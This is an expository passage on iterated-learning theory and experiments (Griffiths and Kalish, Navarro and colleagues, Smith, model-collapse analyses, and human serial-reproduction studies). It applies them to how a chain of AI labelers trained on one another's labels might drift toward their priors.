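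Recording labels this way also removes the random mistakes that let a chain move in both directions. In Griffiths and Kalish's formula, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero makes the long-run share of the favoured rule equal to 1, as long as some batches are uninformative. Suppose a chain begins with lenient labels, and one batch in twenty contains no painkiller answers. Each labeler copies the lenient rule perfectly until such a batch arrives. The labeler who learns from that batch adopts the strict rule because its prior favours it, even if that prior is only 0.51, and every later labeler copies the strict rule. Half of all lenient chains would have switched after about 14 generations, and none would ever switch back.

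This inference comes from an idealized calculation, and real labels are messier. A model's most probable answer can be wrong in the same way on many similar questions. But the calculation gives a reason to think that the choice between sampled and most-probable labels could affect where a chain ends. If the company drew each label at random according to the model's probabilities, a 60 to 40 judgment would produce roughly 60 labels of one kind for every 40 of the other. The labels would be noisier, but if the learner's training also met the theorem's other conditions, the chain would converge to the prior rather than exaggerate it.

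Smith and Kirby describe a family of learners that includes some between sampling and maximizing. These learners raise each posterior probability to a power $r$ and then choose in proportion to the results. Sampling corresponds to $r=1$, and maximizing is the limit as $r$ grows. In the painkiller example with one label that is right 90 percent of the time, $r=2$ gives a long-run share of 75 percent strict, between the 80 percent for sampling and the 50 percent for maximizing. If the label is right 70 percent of the time, $r=2$ gives 91 percent strict. Language models have a similar setting called temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, but it affects what a model writes and not the rule it learns.

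Smith and Kirby also found that natural selection would favour maximizers if people benefited from speaking the same language as their peers, because two maximizers who learn from the same source are more likely to arrive at the same language. A strong bias had no advantage over a weak one, since among maximizers both led to the same languages. If strong biases were at all harder to maintain, evolution would favour the weakest nonzero bias. A company that chose its labeling method by how consistently successive models agreed might also select for maximizing, and so create the conditions under which slight preferences become universal.

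### When some learners are harder to persuade

The other assumption was that all learners have the same prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) showed in *When extremists win* that when learners have different priors, the chain often doesn't settle at the average of those priors.

In the first simulation, each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produces ten sentences for the next learner. The learners sample from their posteriors. Half of them have a weak bias toward the rule and expect 67 percent of sentences to follow it. The other half have a strong bias against the rule and expect 9 percent. The average expectation is 38 percent, but the chain settles at 27 percent.

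The two groups differ in how much evidence their priors are worth. The weak prior has the same effect as having already heard three sentences, two of which followed the rule. The strong prior has the same effect as having heard eleven, only one of which did. After hearing ten new sentences, a weakly biased learner bases 3/13 of its estimate on its prior, while a strongly biased learner bases 11/21 on its prior. In this model, the long-run average weights each prior expectation by that fraction:

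$$\frac{0.23\times 0.67+0.52\times 0.09}{0.23+0.52}\approx 0.27$$

The strongly biased learners therefore have more than twice the influence of the others, although the groups are the same size. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners followed the rule 36 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent on their own. The strongly biased learners followed it 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent on their own.

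Passing on more data makes the imbalance worse. The same formula gives a long-run average of 35 percent with one sentence per generation and 27 percent with ten, and the average approaches 21 percent as the number grows. When all learners share a prior, more data only delays convergence, but in a mixed chain it also moves the end point toward the bias of the learners who are hardest to persuade. The other learners copy what they hear more closely when they get more data, so they pass on that bias. In a more general simulation, Navarro and colleagues likewise found that learners with strong biases dominated more as more data passed between generations.

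A small minority of learners with a strong bias can shift the whole chain. Navarro and colleagues gave 95 percent of learners no preference about how often the rule should hold, and gave the other 5 percent a prior equivalent to having seen 101 sentences, 100 of which followed the rule. The average prior expectation was 52 percent, but the chain ended up following the rule almost 80 percent of the time. This is consistent with 100 sentences per generation, for which the formula gives 78 percent, compared with 61 percent for ten sentences. When the learners were maximizers, nearly all of them had adopted the rule by the hundredth generation.

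The formula gives only the average, and only for this model. The full distribution of responses in the mixed chain did not resemble a blend of the two groups' priors. It can also be hard to predict which biases a mixed chain will distort. In another simulation, learners sorted eight items into two categories, using a standard psychological model of categorization that isn't framed in Bayesian terms. The learners differed in how broadly they generalized. Mixing them had little effect on the average tendency to group neighbouring items together, but greatly changed how evenly they divided the items between the categories. Navarro and colleagues write that they did not expect this difference.

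The title *When extremists win* also needs a qualification. Navarro and colleagues ran further simulations in which every learner had its own bias, testing six combinations of how the biases were spread and who held them most firmly. The average shifted substantially in only one, where the biases were lopsided and the most extreme learners were also the most confident. In the other five, confident learners on opposite sides cancelled each other out or the extreme learners had no extra confidence. Ferdinand and Zuidema had earlier mixed sampling learners with different priors and found that the chain averaged those priors, which Navarro and colleagues attribute to the learners' biases being equally strong. All six combinations made the learners more alike, so a mixed chain can hide disagreement even when it barely changes the average.

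For AI labelers, this suggests that the number of models from each family matters less than how hard that family is to retrain. If a company alternated between two families of base model, its labels might settle near the judgments of the family that is harder to retrain. Training time would also matter, because a model that trains only briefly on its predecessor's labels keeps more of its original tendencies. Both points are inferences from the simulations.

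### A test with Australians and Americans

Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea with people. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked who would be prime minister afterward and offered four names. Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten led the two main parties, John Howard was a retired Australian prime minister, and Gordon Brown was a former prime minister of Britain. The researchers expected most Australians to know that only Turnbull and Shorten were possible, and expected most Americans not to know this.

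Eighty people gave a probability for each name without advice. The Australians gave Turnbull 47 percent and Shorten 35 percent. The Americans spread their guesses almost evenly, with 28 percent for Turnbull, 21 for Shorten, 29 for Howard and 23 for Brown. Another 320 people, 196 in the United States and 124 at a university in Sydney, read some advice before answering. They were asked to imagine that it came from a friend in a bar who followed Australian politics closely but had had several drinks. The researchers randomly chose which name the friend recommended.

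Sixty percent of the Americans took the advice. The Australians chose Turnbull 58 percent of the time, largely regardless of what the friend said. The researchers then used these answers to simulate chains. If one person in a chain answered "Turnbull", the next answer came from a randomly chosen participant whose friend had recommended Turnbull. The researchers could mix Australians and Americans in any proportion by changing how often they drew from each group.

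In an all-American chain, Brown was the most common answer, at 42 percent, and Turnbull had 30 percent. Turnbull became the most common answer once 10 to 20 percent of the chain was Australian. When 90 percent of the chain was Australian, the remaining Americans chose Turnbull 47 percent of the time and Brown 24 percent. The Australians' answers changed much less as Americans joined the chain. In this case the Australians were also better informed, so their influence made the Americans' answers more sensible.

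The result supports the simulations, with some limits. Nobody in the experiment received an answer from an actual predecessor. The researchers argue that this makes no difference, because each answer depended only on the advice the person saw. That is reasonable for a single question with four possible answers. But the chain was a poor measure of the prior even for one group. Participants in the all-American chain chose Brown 42 percent of the time, while only 23 percent of Americans who answered without advice chose him. Navarro and colleagues note that a chain might exaggerate the prior if participants picked the answer they thought most likely. But exaggeration alone should have favoured Howard, whom the Americans considered slightly more likely. The unadvised group included only 38 Americans, so chance may explain part of the gap.

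### Counting the same evidence twice

A chain can also fail to converge to the prior even when all its learners share that prior and sample from their posteriors. Navarro and colleagues show this with a jury of twelve that takes a straw poll in a civil case. Each juror writes a vote on a notepad, tears off the sheet and passes the pad on. The sheets are so thin that the next juror can read the previous vote from the indentations.

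All the jurors heard the same trial, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the evidence favours the plaintiff. Each also treats the previous juror's vote as a separate piece of evidence that is right 90 percent of the time. After seeing a vote for the defendant, a juror votes for the plaintiff with probability

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.4}=0.143$$

After seeing a vote for the plaintiff, a juror votes for the defendant with probability

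$$\frac{0.1\times 0.4}{0.1\times 0.4+0.9\times 0.6}=0.069$$

The long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is therefore 0.143/(0.143+0.069), or about 67 percent. The probability of a vote for the plaintiff rises from 60 percent for the first juror to about 67 percent by the twelfth, although no juror has learned anything new about the case.

The jurors go wrong because they count the trial evidence twice, once in forming their own opinion and again through the vote they see on the pad, which the same evidence shaped. In the shorter version of this work, published in 2017, Navarro and colleagues explain that this breaks a condition of the original theorem, since the jurors are wrong about how their data came about. If the jurors understood the situation, they would give the previous vote no weight, and the chain would stay at 60 percent.

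The exaggeration can at most match the effect of counting the evidence exactly twice. That would square the odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, giving 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. As the jurors' trust in the previous vote approaches certainty, the long-run share approaches this limit, but the chain takes longer and longer to settle. With complete trust, every juror copies the first one, so the chance of a vote for the plaintiff stays at 60 percent.

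The jurors also agree far more than their evidence justifies. In the simulation, the most common result was twelve votes for the plaintiff, and the next most common was twelve for the defendant. With the probabilities above, about 27 percent of these juries would vote unanimously for the plaintiff, compared with about 0.2 percent if the jurors voted independently. Someone who saw the unanimous vote and assumed that the jurors had not influenced each other would think the case was overwhelming.

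Navarro and colleagues then replaced half the jurors with people who ignore the previous vote and give the plaintiff a 40 percent chance. The average prior was now 50 percent, but the chain settled at 43 percent. As with the Australians, the people who ignored others had the most influence. The 43 percent figure matches 95 percent trust in the previous vote, which the 2017 version uses. With 90 percent trust, the same calculation gives 45 percent.

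AI labelers with shared pretraining data could make the same mistake as the jurors. Two models trained on much the same web text might both favour the strict rule on painkillers because of that text. When the first model marks an answer "unacceptable", the label partly reflects text the second model was also trained on. If training then updates the second model as though the label were independent evidence, that text counts twice. With a prior of 0.8 for the strict rule and the jurors' 90 percent trust in the previous judgment, the chain would end up strict 92 percent of the time.

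This is an inference, since Navarro and colleagues did not study language models, and it depends on what the second model is supposed to learn. If the goal is to reproduce the first model's rule, the label is new evidence, because the web text did not show which rule the first model had adopted. The original theorem covers this case, and a chain of sampling learners that weighted the labels correctly would converge to 80 percent. If the goal is to find out whether the answer is acceptable, a label from a model trained on the same text adds little. Training on labels does not by itself separate these two goals. A company could check for the problem by testing whether successive models become more confident about a topic for which people have supplied no new labels.

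## What changes when learners also get evidence from outside the chain

A company that trained labelers on one another's labels would probably still pay for some human labels. It might buy a few hundred for every generation, or mix part of the first batch back into later ones. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem covers neither case, because it assumes that each learner sees only data from its predecessor. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) states that convergence to the prior fails when learners also get outside data.

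The proof of convergence to the prior fails at the step where the two copies of $P(d)$ cancel, because batches no longer occur as often as the learner expects. If lenient people write some of the labels, "acceptable" appears more often than learners with a prior of 80 percent on "strict" would expect. The outside source influences every generation, as the prior does, so the chain ends somewhere between the two.

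### An occasional lesson from the original rule

The painkiller example can show how far an outside source moves the chain's end point. The numbers are invented.

Suppose the people who labeled the first batch were lenient. In each generation there is a chance $a$ that the new labeler learns from labels those people wrote, and otherwise it learns from its predecessor's labels. It cannot tell which. Let $q$ be the probability that a lenient teacher's pupil turns out strict, let $L$ be the second eigenvalue, and let $s_n$ be the probability that labeler $n$ is strict. A labeler that learns from its predecessor is strict with probability $q+L\,s_{n-1}$. A labeler that learns from the people is strict with probability $q$, because they are lenient. Combining the two cases gives

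$$s_n=(1-a)(q+L\,s_{n-1})+a\,q=q+(1-a)L\,s_{n-1}$$

In the long run $s_n$ and $s_{n-1}$ are equal, so

$$s=\frac{q}{1-(1-a)L}$$

With one label per generation, $q$ is 0.374 and $L$ is 0.532. If one generation in five learns from the people ($a = 0.2$), the long-run share of strict labelers is 0.65. With three labels, $q$ falls to 0.106 and $L$ rises to 0.867, so the share for the same $a$ falls to 0.35. The table gives the share for other values.

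| Chance of learning from the people | One label | Three labels | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

In a closed chain of sampling learners, batch size affected only the speed of convergence, but when learners also get outside evidence, it affects what the chain converges to as well. Lessons from the people push only toward leniency, and their frequency doesn't depend on batch size. With ten labels per batch, a lenient labeler's successor turns strict only about once in 530 generations, so a lesson every five generations keeps nearly the whole chain lenient. With one label, the successor turns strict more than a third of the time, so the effect of a lesson mostly disappears before the next one.

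A company that has people label one generation in every hundred might find that this protects every judgment with ten relevant labels per batch fairly well. But a judgment on a rare topic, with only one relevant label per batch, would still end up almost exactly at the prior.

### Why fresh evidence doesn't pile up

Even though people keep supplying new labels, the strict share at best approaches $q$, the share among labelers that learn directly from the people. It does not fall below $q$ for any value of $a$.

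In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) found the same limit in a related design, mathematically and in experiments with people. Each learner saw some data from the environment and some from the previous learner, and could not tell which was which. Learners at the end of the chain did no better than a learner who had seen only the environment's data. When learners instead passed on how plausible they found each hypothesis, knowledge accumulated, because each learner could use its predecessor's posterior as its own prior. This has the same effect as seeing all the outside data that earlier learners had seen.

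The difference is large in the painkiller example. If every batch contains one label from the lenient people and one from the predecessor, the chain settles at a 43 percent chance of a labeler being strict. This is slightly worse than the 37 percent for a labeler that sees only a single human label. If each labeler instead added one human label to the full posterior it inherited and passed on the result, the tenth labeler would have learned from ten human labels and would have a 0.2 percent chance of being strict.

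If each model started from its predecessor's weights, the chain might come closer to passing on a posterior, since the weights could preserve what earlier models learned from human labels. This is an inference. But if the company also trained each model on its predecessor's labels, the same evidence would count twice, as it did for the jurors.

Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case, where people passed on a conclusion but not how sure they were of it. They recruited 927 people online for 45 chains. Each participant decided which of eight blocks were "blickets", a made-up category. Participants saw two, four or six of the blocks on a machine that lit up 90 percent of the time for a blicket and 10 percent of the time for anything else. Everyone after the first generation also saw how the previous participant had sorted all eight blocks, and knew that this was another person's opinion.

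When people saw two blocks tested on the machine, generations two through six made fewer errors than the first generation, which had no earlier opinions to use. Accuracy then leveled off. When people saw six blocks tested, they did well on their own, and the earlier opinions added little. For the hardest category, people who saw two blocks tested did no better than chance at sorting the other blocks, even though each generation got new evidence from a fairly reliable machine and some of those chains ran for thirty generations.

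### When the questions themselves carry evidence

Outside evidence can enter a chain even when the predecessor produces every label, because each batch also contains the answers being labeled, and those depend on what users ask.

Evidence from outside the chain makes no difference in the original proof, because Griffiths and Kalish assume that a language implies nothing about which events in the world are likely. Perfors and Navarro dropped that assumption in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014). Their theory first appeared in a conference paper, *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011), which also describes an experiment in detail.

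Write $x$ for the events that a learner sees and $y$ for the words its predecessor used to describe them. If some languages fit some worlds better than others, then seeing $x$ alone already changes the learner's beliefs, from $P(h)$ to $P(h\mid x)$. The events come from the world with probability $Q(x)$, whatever language the predecessor speaks. Perfors and Navarro show that the chain then settles at approximately

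$$\pi(h)=\sum_x P(h\mid x)\,Q(x)$$

This is the average belief of a learner who has observed events in the world but heard no one speak. With no events to observe, it reduces to the prior. The result is approximate because it assumes that each learner's events are representative, so that different learners' samples support similar beliefs.

A labeler might, for example, consider the mix of questions in a typical batch twice as likely if the company's rule is lenient. Its probability for the lenient rule then rises from 20 percent to a third before it reads any labels. If every batch has such a mix, every labeler in effect starts from a third, and the chain settles there. Three times as many questions of the same kind would make the mix eight times as likely under the lenient rule, and the chain would settle at two thirds, so the end point again depends on the amount of data.

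Perfors and Navarro asked people to learn names for 36 squares, which came in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In the control condition, the sizes and shades were evenly spaced. The size condition had a gap in the middle of the sizes, so three were small and three were large. The color condition had a similar gap between the dark and light shades. Each condition had two chains of 20 people. The first person in each chain learned random three-letter words for half the squares and then had to name all 36. Those names went to the next person.

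The number of words fell sharply in the first few generations, as it usually does in such experiments. To see how people had divided up the squares, Perfors and Navarro compared the final languages with two simple splits, one into small and large squares and the other into dark and light. Their measure of similarity is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match no better than chance.

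| Condition | Match with the size split | Match with the color split |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gap in sizes | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gap in colors | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The effect is large and in the predicted direction, but each figure averages only two chains, and Perfors and Navarro call the results somewhat preliminary. They also started every chain from random words. A stricter test, which they suggest, would start a chain in the color condition with a language that sorts by size and see whether the language changes.

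The result can also be read as consistent with the original theorem. Everyone in a condition worked with the same 36 squares, so they could be said to share a prior that already took the squares into account, and the chains converged to that prior. Perfors and Navarro reply that this reading works only if all learners have seen exactly the same items, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Under either reading, a company would need to know what users ask about, as well as examine the base model, to predict where its labelers would settle. If the mix of questions changed, the judgments might move even though the base model and the training method stayed the same.

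### Learning from several predecessors at once

A company might collect labels from many models to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) studied learning from multiple speakers in a very large population of sampling learners with two possible grammars. If all of a learner's sentences come from one randomly chosen speaker, the distribution of grammars in the population converges to the prior, as Griffiths and Kalish had shown. If each sentence can come from a different speaker, nearly all learners end up using the same grammar.

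The learners in this model assume that everything they hear follows a single grammar. Smith set the error rate at 5 percent, so a sentence is 19 times as likely under the grammar it fits as under the other. A learner who hears two sentences of one kind and one of the other therefore treats the majority grammar as 19 times better supported. The mixture actually reflects a divided population, so this inference makes small majorities grow in every generation.

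When the prior for the first grammar is 0.6 and each learner gets three sentences, 98 percent of the population ends up with that grammar if more than about 45 percent start with it. If fewer do, the other grammar becomes dominant. The starting proportions therefore have a permanent effect, which they never have in the single-teacher version.

More data makes the takeover stronger. When the two grammars start out equally common and the first has a prior of 0.51, its final share is 55 percent with two sentences per learner and 98 percent with three. For the maximizing learners in the previous section, by contrast, Kirby and colleagues found that less data exaggerated the prior more. Two teachers are enough to produce the takeover. With a prior of 0.6 and twelve sentences, the first grammar's final share is 60 percent with one teacher and nearly 100 percent with two.

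In a version with 27 grammars, Smith found that some grammars with a high or middling prior ended up rarer than grammars with the lowest prior, because they competed with a similar grammar that had become dominant. A company therefore could not infer from its labelers' judgments what their pretraining favoured, or even which of two rules it favoured more.

In the painkiller example, suppose each labeler gets three labels, each from a different, randomly chosen member of the previous generation. About 96 percent of labelers then end up strict, compared with 80 percent when all three labels come from one predecessor. Pooling labels from models with the same prior makes the drift worse. Smith adds that a learner who understood that its data came from several speakers, who might disagree, could interpret a mixed sample correctly, and the original theorem might then hold again. It is unclear whether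 training on pooled labels produces anything like that understanding, but recording which model wrote each label would at least make it possible.

### How fast the batches must grow

Additional teachers from the same population add no new information about the original rule. A company with no fresh human labels could instead try to pass on enough data to preserve the rule. Chazelle and Wang showed that when learners choose between distinct rules, batches need to grow only with the logarithm of the generation number, as in the earlier calculation of 29, 44 and 58 labels.

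Judgments on a numerical scale need much more data, because small errors are always possible and they add up. Each generation moves the expected judgment toward the prior by a fraction roughly proportional to one over the batch size, so the total movement stays small only if those fractions have a small sum over the whole chain. Increasing the batch size in proportion to the generation number is not quite enough, but Chazelle and Wang proved that slightly faster growth is sufficient.

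Suppose the noise in a single label has the same variance as the prior, and the company wants the expected judgment to move no more than a tenth of the way from its starting point to the prior's average. One schedule that satisfies the formula uses 30 labels in the first generation, about 950 in the tenth and 30,000 in the hundredth.

In another version, each learner picks its teacher at random from everyone earlier in the chain, including the original teacher. Growth can then be much slower, only slightly faster than logarithmic. Random choice shortens the line of descent, so the hundredth learner is on average only about five steps from the original teacher instead of a hundred. A company could do something similar by archiving every batch and training each new labeler on one chosen at random.

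If the people who labeled the first batch held different rules, Chazelle and Wang's method of growing batches can keep the chain within that group of rules, but it cannot preserve the proportion of people who held each one. A 70 to 30 split among people could become 40 to 60 among models without violating the method's guarantee.

### How much fresh data recovers the truth

The most detailed results on mixing fresh data with model output come from research on model collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) analyzes a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next word by counting how often it occurred in the training data. At generation $t$, the model trains on $n_t$ examples. Each example comes from the true source with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise from the previous model. The examples are not labeled by source.

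Let $R_t$ be the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Bakshi and Chakraborty derive an exact rule for how it changes:

$$R_t=\frac{V}{n_t}+(1-\alpha_t)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\right)R_{t-1}$$

Here $V$ is the expected error of a model trained on a single fresh example. The first term is new random error from the finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The second is error from the previous model, which fresh data reduce to $(1-\alpha_t)^2$ times its previous value.

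If the sample size and the share of fresh data both stay fixed, the error levels off but never falls below the first model's. With 1,000 examples per generation, it levels off at about 1.3 times the first model's error if half the data are fresh, and at about 5 times if a tenth are fresh. With no fresh data, it reaches 1,000 times the first model's error.

If the share of fresh data stays above a fixed positive minimum and the sample size grows without limit, however slowly, the model's estimates converge to the true probabilities. They also converge if the share shrinks toward zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity and the samples grow fast enough to keep the sum of $1/n_t$ finite. For example, the share could fall as $1/t$ while the sample size grows as $t^2$.

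Without fresh data after the first generation, growing samples can hold the error close to the first model's but cannot reduce it below that level. Keeping all the old data cannot reduce it below that level either, although with a fixed number of new examples per generation it limits the error to about 2.6 times the first model's, compared with 1,000 times. Repeated human examples and model output add no information about the true source beyond what the original data contained. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove a more general version of this result for any convex measure of error.

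They also consider filtering out model-written examples. Suppose a tenth of the examples are fresh, and a detector mistakenly discards 10 percent of those and keeps 30 percent of the model-written ones. The fresh share rises to 25 percent, but the batch shrinks to about a third of its size. A labeling company could filter more accurately, since it knows which labels its own models wrote.

These results concern random error, because a model that only counts frequencies has no prior to drift toward. The learners discussed earlier, who estimate an average, do have a prior. Suppose the prior and the observations have equal variances. If each learner sees ten observations, two of them fresh, the chain settles a third of the way from the truth to the prior's average. With a hundred observations, twenty of them fresh, it settles about 5 percent of the way. A constant share of fresh data leaves some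 permanent bias toward the prior, though larger batches can reduce it. A later section covers experiments that mix human and model-written data, which test how well such calculations carry over to real language models.

### What counts as good outside evidence

Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that fresh data come from exactly the distribution the model is meant to learn, and that this distribution never changes. For a labeling company, fresh labels would have to come from people who apply the intended rule with no shared bias. The same assumption holds in the extended painkiller example, since the people who give the occasional lessons are all lenient and as reliable as any other teacher. Chazelle and Wang need no fresh data, but their method preserves whatever the first teacher believed, including any mistakes.

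Perfors and Navarro assume only that each learner sees a representative sample of the world, not that the world favors a correct language. This assumption would fail if a company selected unusual or difficult answers for labeling, because its labelers would see a different mix of answers than its users see.

A biased outside source influences a chain as strongly as a good one. Suppose half the people who give the lessons are strict, although the company wants the lenient rule. With lessons in one generation in five and three labels per generation, the chain ends up 63 percent strict instead of 35. With ten labels per generation, it ends up 50 percent strict, the same proportion as among the people giving the lessons. More labels per generation bring the chain closer to its outside source, whether or not that source is right.

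Human labels can also fail to provide outside evidence. If labelers consult the current model and copy its answer half the time, only half of the supposed lessons come from people. In the three-label example, the chance of a real lesson falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the strict share rises from 35 to 48 percent. Bakshi and Chakraborty raise a slower version of this problem. As AI-written text fills the internet, it may change how people write, and then even data written by people would partly reflect earlier models' output.

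## Experiments with chains of people

Psychologists ran chains of people long before there was a convergence theorem to test. In Frederic Bartlett's method, which he called serial reproduction, one person saw a picture or read a story and reconstructed it from memory, and the next person was given that reconstruction. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes two of his best-known chains, published in 1932. In one, English speakers retold a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and many supernatural details disappeared or were replaced by things familiar in English life. In the other, people redrew an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, and over many copies it turned into a cat.

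Bartlett concluded that cultural expectations bias what people remember, and that the chain exaggerates the bias. The drawings fit this conclusion, but almost any outcome would have, because nobody had measured beforehand what his participants expected an unfamiliar drawing to look like. Whatever the owl had turned into, he could have inferred a bias toward it. A test of convergence needs a bias that researchers know before the chain starts, and chains with several different starting points to show whether they end up in the same place.

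### Rising and falling lines

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky met both requirements in 2007 with a task in which people learn how one quantity depends on another. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to guess the height of the matching vertical bar. During training, the computer then showed the correct height. Earlier studies had found that people's first guesses in such tasks follow a rising straight line (the longer one bar, the taller the other) and that people learn this relationship with the least practice.

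The researchers recruited 288 psychology students and arranged them in 32 chains of nine. Each student trained on 50 pairs of bars and then answered 50 test questions without feedback, half of which used bars from the training set. Those answers became the next student's training pairs, though the students didn't know this. The first student in each chain trained on pairs that followed a rising line, a falling line, or a U-shaped curve, or on random pairs, with eight chains for each of the four conditions.

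By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had reached a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled. All eight chains that began with a falling line kept it for at least one generation, and three chains that started from the curve or the random pairs also produced a falling line.

If people give falling lines a small prior probability, the theorem predicts that a few chains will be on a falling line at any given time. One of the exceptions, the chain that began with random pairs and settled on a falling line, fits this prediction well because nothing in its starting data suggested a falling line.

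The other two falling chains had started with a falling line, so they may have been slow to leave it. If a chain had a 15 percent chance of leaving the falling line in each generation and never returned, it would have a 23 percent chance of still being there after nine generations. About two chains out of eight would then still show a falling line, even though every chain would eventually leave it.

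Nine generations therefore can't establish a stationary distribution. Doing so would require following chains long enough to see them leave a rule and return to it, or showing that the share of falling lines is the same whatever the start. Two of the eight chains that started with a falling line ended on one, compared with one of the other 24, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Even if every chain had converged, 28 out of 32 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent. Kalish and colleagues wrote that mapping the distribution would take much more data.

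### Categories that people find easy or hard

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, tried to predict the whole course of a chain as well as its end. They showed people drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any set of four. The 70 possible species fall into six types, and psychologists had known since 1961 which types people learn easily. People most easily learn species defined by a single feature, such as all the amoebae with black nuclei, followed by species that depend on two features.

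Each participant saw two members of a species and picked the species they thought the two came from. The computer then drew two members of the chosen species and showed them to the same participant on a later trial, so each chain was made up of one person's answers. Each participant had six chains, one starting from each type of species, and each chain ran for ten rounds.

The researchers estimated from people's choices that the prior put 69 percent on single-feature species, 14 percent on two-feature species, and the rest on the other four types. By the second or third round the chains had come close to these shares, whatever type they started from. In a second experiment people saw three members of the species, which left five possible species to choose from instead of fifteen. The estimated prior was similar, with 65 percent on single-feature species, but after ten rounds the chains had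 not fully converged, and those with different starts still differed. The proof predicts this slower convergence when learners get more data.

The Bayesian model's predictions for the share of each type in each round correlated with the actual shares at 0.99 or better in both experiments. This close fit is less impressive because the researchers estimated the prior from the same people's choices and left out anyone whose choices looked more like random responding than like the model. That removed 48 of 117 people in the first experiment and 9 of 73 in the second. The 1961 ranking of types is independent evidence, though, and it agrees with the estimated prior for every type but one.

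### Biases set by the experimenters

Xu and Griffiths gave people a bias, rather than relying on the ones they already had, and tested whether judgments at the end of the chain shifted toward it. Participants imagined that they worked at a fish farm and learned to tell farm fish from ocean fish. The farm fish averaged 3.66 centimeters wide for one group and 4.72 centimeters for the other. Each person then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it from memory. The next person in the chain saw the adjusted fish.

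Each group formed a chain of 18 people who passed along the widths of 120 fish, and both chains started from the same spread of widths. By the 18th person, the average width was 3.20 centimeters in the first group and 3.68 in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the final comparison is between the answers of two individuals, because all 120 fish in a group passed through the same 18 people.

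A second experiment gives better evidence. Forty people each produced their own chains, as in the amoeba study, and the averages were 3.32 and 4.01 centimeters. But it can't show that the starting width stops mattering, because Xu and Griffiths excluded participants whose chains did not converge.

In both experiments, the fish ended up narrower than the ones people had trained on. Xu and Griffiths suggest that people blended the training with their existing beliefs about fish, and a third experiment partly supports this. In chains of people with no training, the fish averaged 3.54 centimeters wide. A blend of that width and the 4.72 centimeters of the wide training fish could explain the results for the group that trained on wide fish. But blending can't explain the other group's averages of 3.20 and 3.32, because a blend would fall between 3.54 and the 3.66 centimeters that group trained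 on.

A slight tendency to draw fish too narrow might explain the rest. In the first experiment, each person moved a fish's width about a third of the way toward the chain's end point. At that rate, drawing every fish 0.1 centimeters too narrow would eventually lower the average width by about 0.3 centimeters. A chain can therefore magnify a small constant error in what people produce, as well as a bias in how they learn, and such an error shifts the chain's end point away from the prior.

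### Chains that get feedback from the world

In the previous section's calculations, a chain with outside evidence ended up somewhere between that evidence and the learners' prior. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, found the same result in people. To find out which shape people drifted toward, they first ran 25 chains of ten people who copied virtual arrowheads from memory. The shape was about 103 pixels wide and 108 pixels long.

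Another 1,000 people, in 100 chains, copied their predecessor's arrowhead and then had four practice hunts to improve it, with a score after each. Thompson and Griffiths made four versions of the task, each with a different best shape. Performance leveled off after about three generations, and people's arrowheads were on average only about a third of the way from the preferred shape to the best one. Scores averaged 950 when the best shape was close to the preferred shape and 856 when it was farthest away. The task was easy, since the score rose smoothly toward a single peak and everyone got accurate feedback.

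An outside source that supplies a good answer only once may have even less lasting effect. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm gave chains of people a very accurate solution that went against their biases. People quickly lost it as they passed it on, unless they encountered it repeatedly. Any solution that can disappear from such a chain eventually will, but the bias made this one disappear sooner.

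### Judgments in which people have a stake

One difference between deciding what a chatbot may say and judging the width of a fish is that people often want a particular answer about the chatbot. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, gave some participants a similar preference in a simple task. Participants saw 100 green and blue dots for one second and judged which color was more common. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and some also earned a point for every dot of one color, whatever they answered. This extra payment gave them no reason to change their answers, but earlier research had shown that people tend to see more of what they hope to see.

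The first experiment had 2,400 participants. Some worked alone, and others belonged to networks in which each generation of eight people saw how the previous eight had voted on the same display. The table shows how often people chose their designated color, which earned extra points for some participants, and how often they were right.

| Condition | Chose the designated color | Correct |
|---|---|---|
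| No extra points, alone | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| No extra points, in a network | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| Extra points, alone | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Extra points, in a network | 61.8% | 64.6% |

When people had a stake in the answer, seeing others' votes made them both more accurate and more biased, so a company that checked only its labelers' accuracy could miss a growing bias.

Hardy and colleagues explain the result with a Bayesian model in which each person combines what they see, their own leaning, and the earlier votes, and treats those votes as unbiased. But the earlier voters had the same leaning, so each generation counts it again, much as Navarro's jurors counted the trial evidence twice. Very little trust in others is enough to produce an effect of this size. Suppose that on a display with no majority, people on their own choose the rewarded color 56.2 percent of the time. If they treat each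 of the eight earlier votes as only 53 percent reliable, the share in the model rises to about 59 percent in the second generation and 60 percent in the third, and levels off at about 61.

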